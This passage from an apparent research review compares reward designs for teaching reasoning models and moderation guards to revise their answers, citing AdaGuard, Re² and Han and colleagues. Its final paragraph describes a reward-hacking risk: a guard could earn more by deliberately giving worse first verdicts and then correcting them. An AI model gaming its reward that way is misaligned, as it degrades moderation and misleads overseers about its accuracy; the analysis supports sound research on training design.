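The clearest example in moderation of training for useful revision is AdaGuard's reward for correcting its no-chain verdict. Outside moderation, *Re²* (2026) describes a method that rewards a model for abandoning a poor line of reasoning. The model gets a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If it restarts, its reward is the expected accuracy of a fresh attempt, estimated from chains with other openings. For example, if an opening leads to the right answer 20% of the time and a fresh attempt does so 60% of the time, continuing gives an average reward of 0.2 and restarting gives 0.6.

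Restarting would help a guard that had started a bad chain, but not one whose initial verdict was the problem, because the guard would read the same prompt again. If the wording misleads it in nine chains out of ten, a new chain will probably end in the same wrong label.

Han, Di and colleagues (2026) found in *Structured Reasoning for Large Language Models* that over 90% of revisions in reasoning models' long chains of thought did not change whether the answer was correct. They trained models to write an answer, judge it true or false in a critique, and then revise it if the critique found an error. Because the first answer is part of the output, anyone can count how often the model overturns it. ConsisGuard and ARBITER do not write an answer before their reasoning.

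Han and colleagues first rewarded correct initial answers and accurate critiques, and then added a reward for revision. This reward is highest for correcting a wrong answer, lower for trying and failing to correct one, lower still for unnecessarily revising a right answer, and lowest for making a right answer wrong. Across mathematics and science tests, the three models they trained averaged 0.7 to 1.3 points higher than with the best standard training method. The final stage trains the first answer as well as the revision, so this gain may not come entirely from better revisions.

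The final stage rewards a correct final answer and adds a bonus for a successful correction, but gives no separate reward for a correct first answer. If the bonus is positive, a model receives more reward for correcting a wrong first answer than for being right from the start. A guard trained this way could show a high correction rate simply because its first verdicts had become worse. AdaGuard is less exposed to this problem because its developers obtain the no-chain verdict in a separate run and also reward the guard for answering correctly without a chain.
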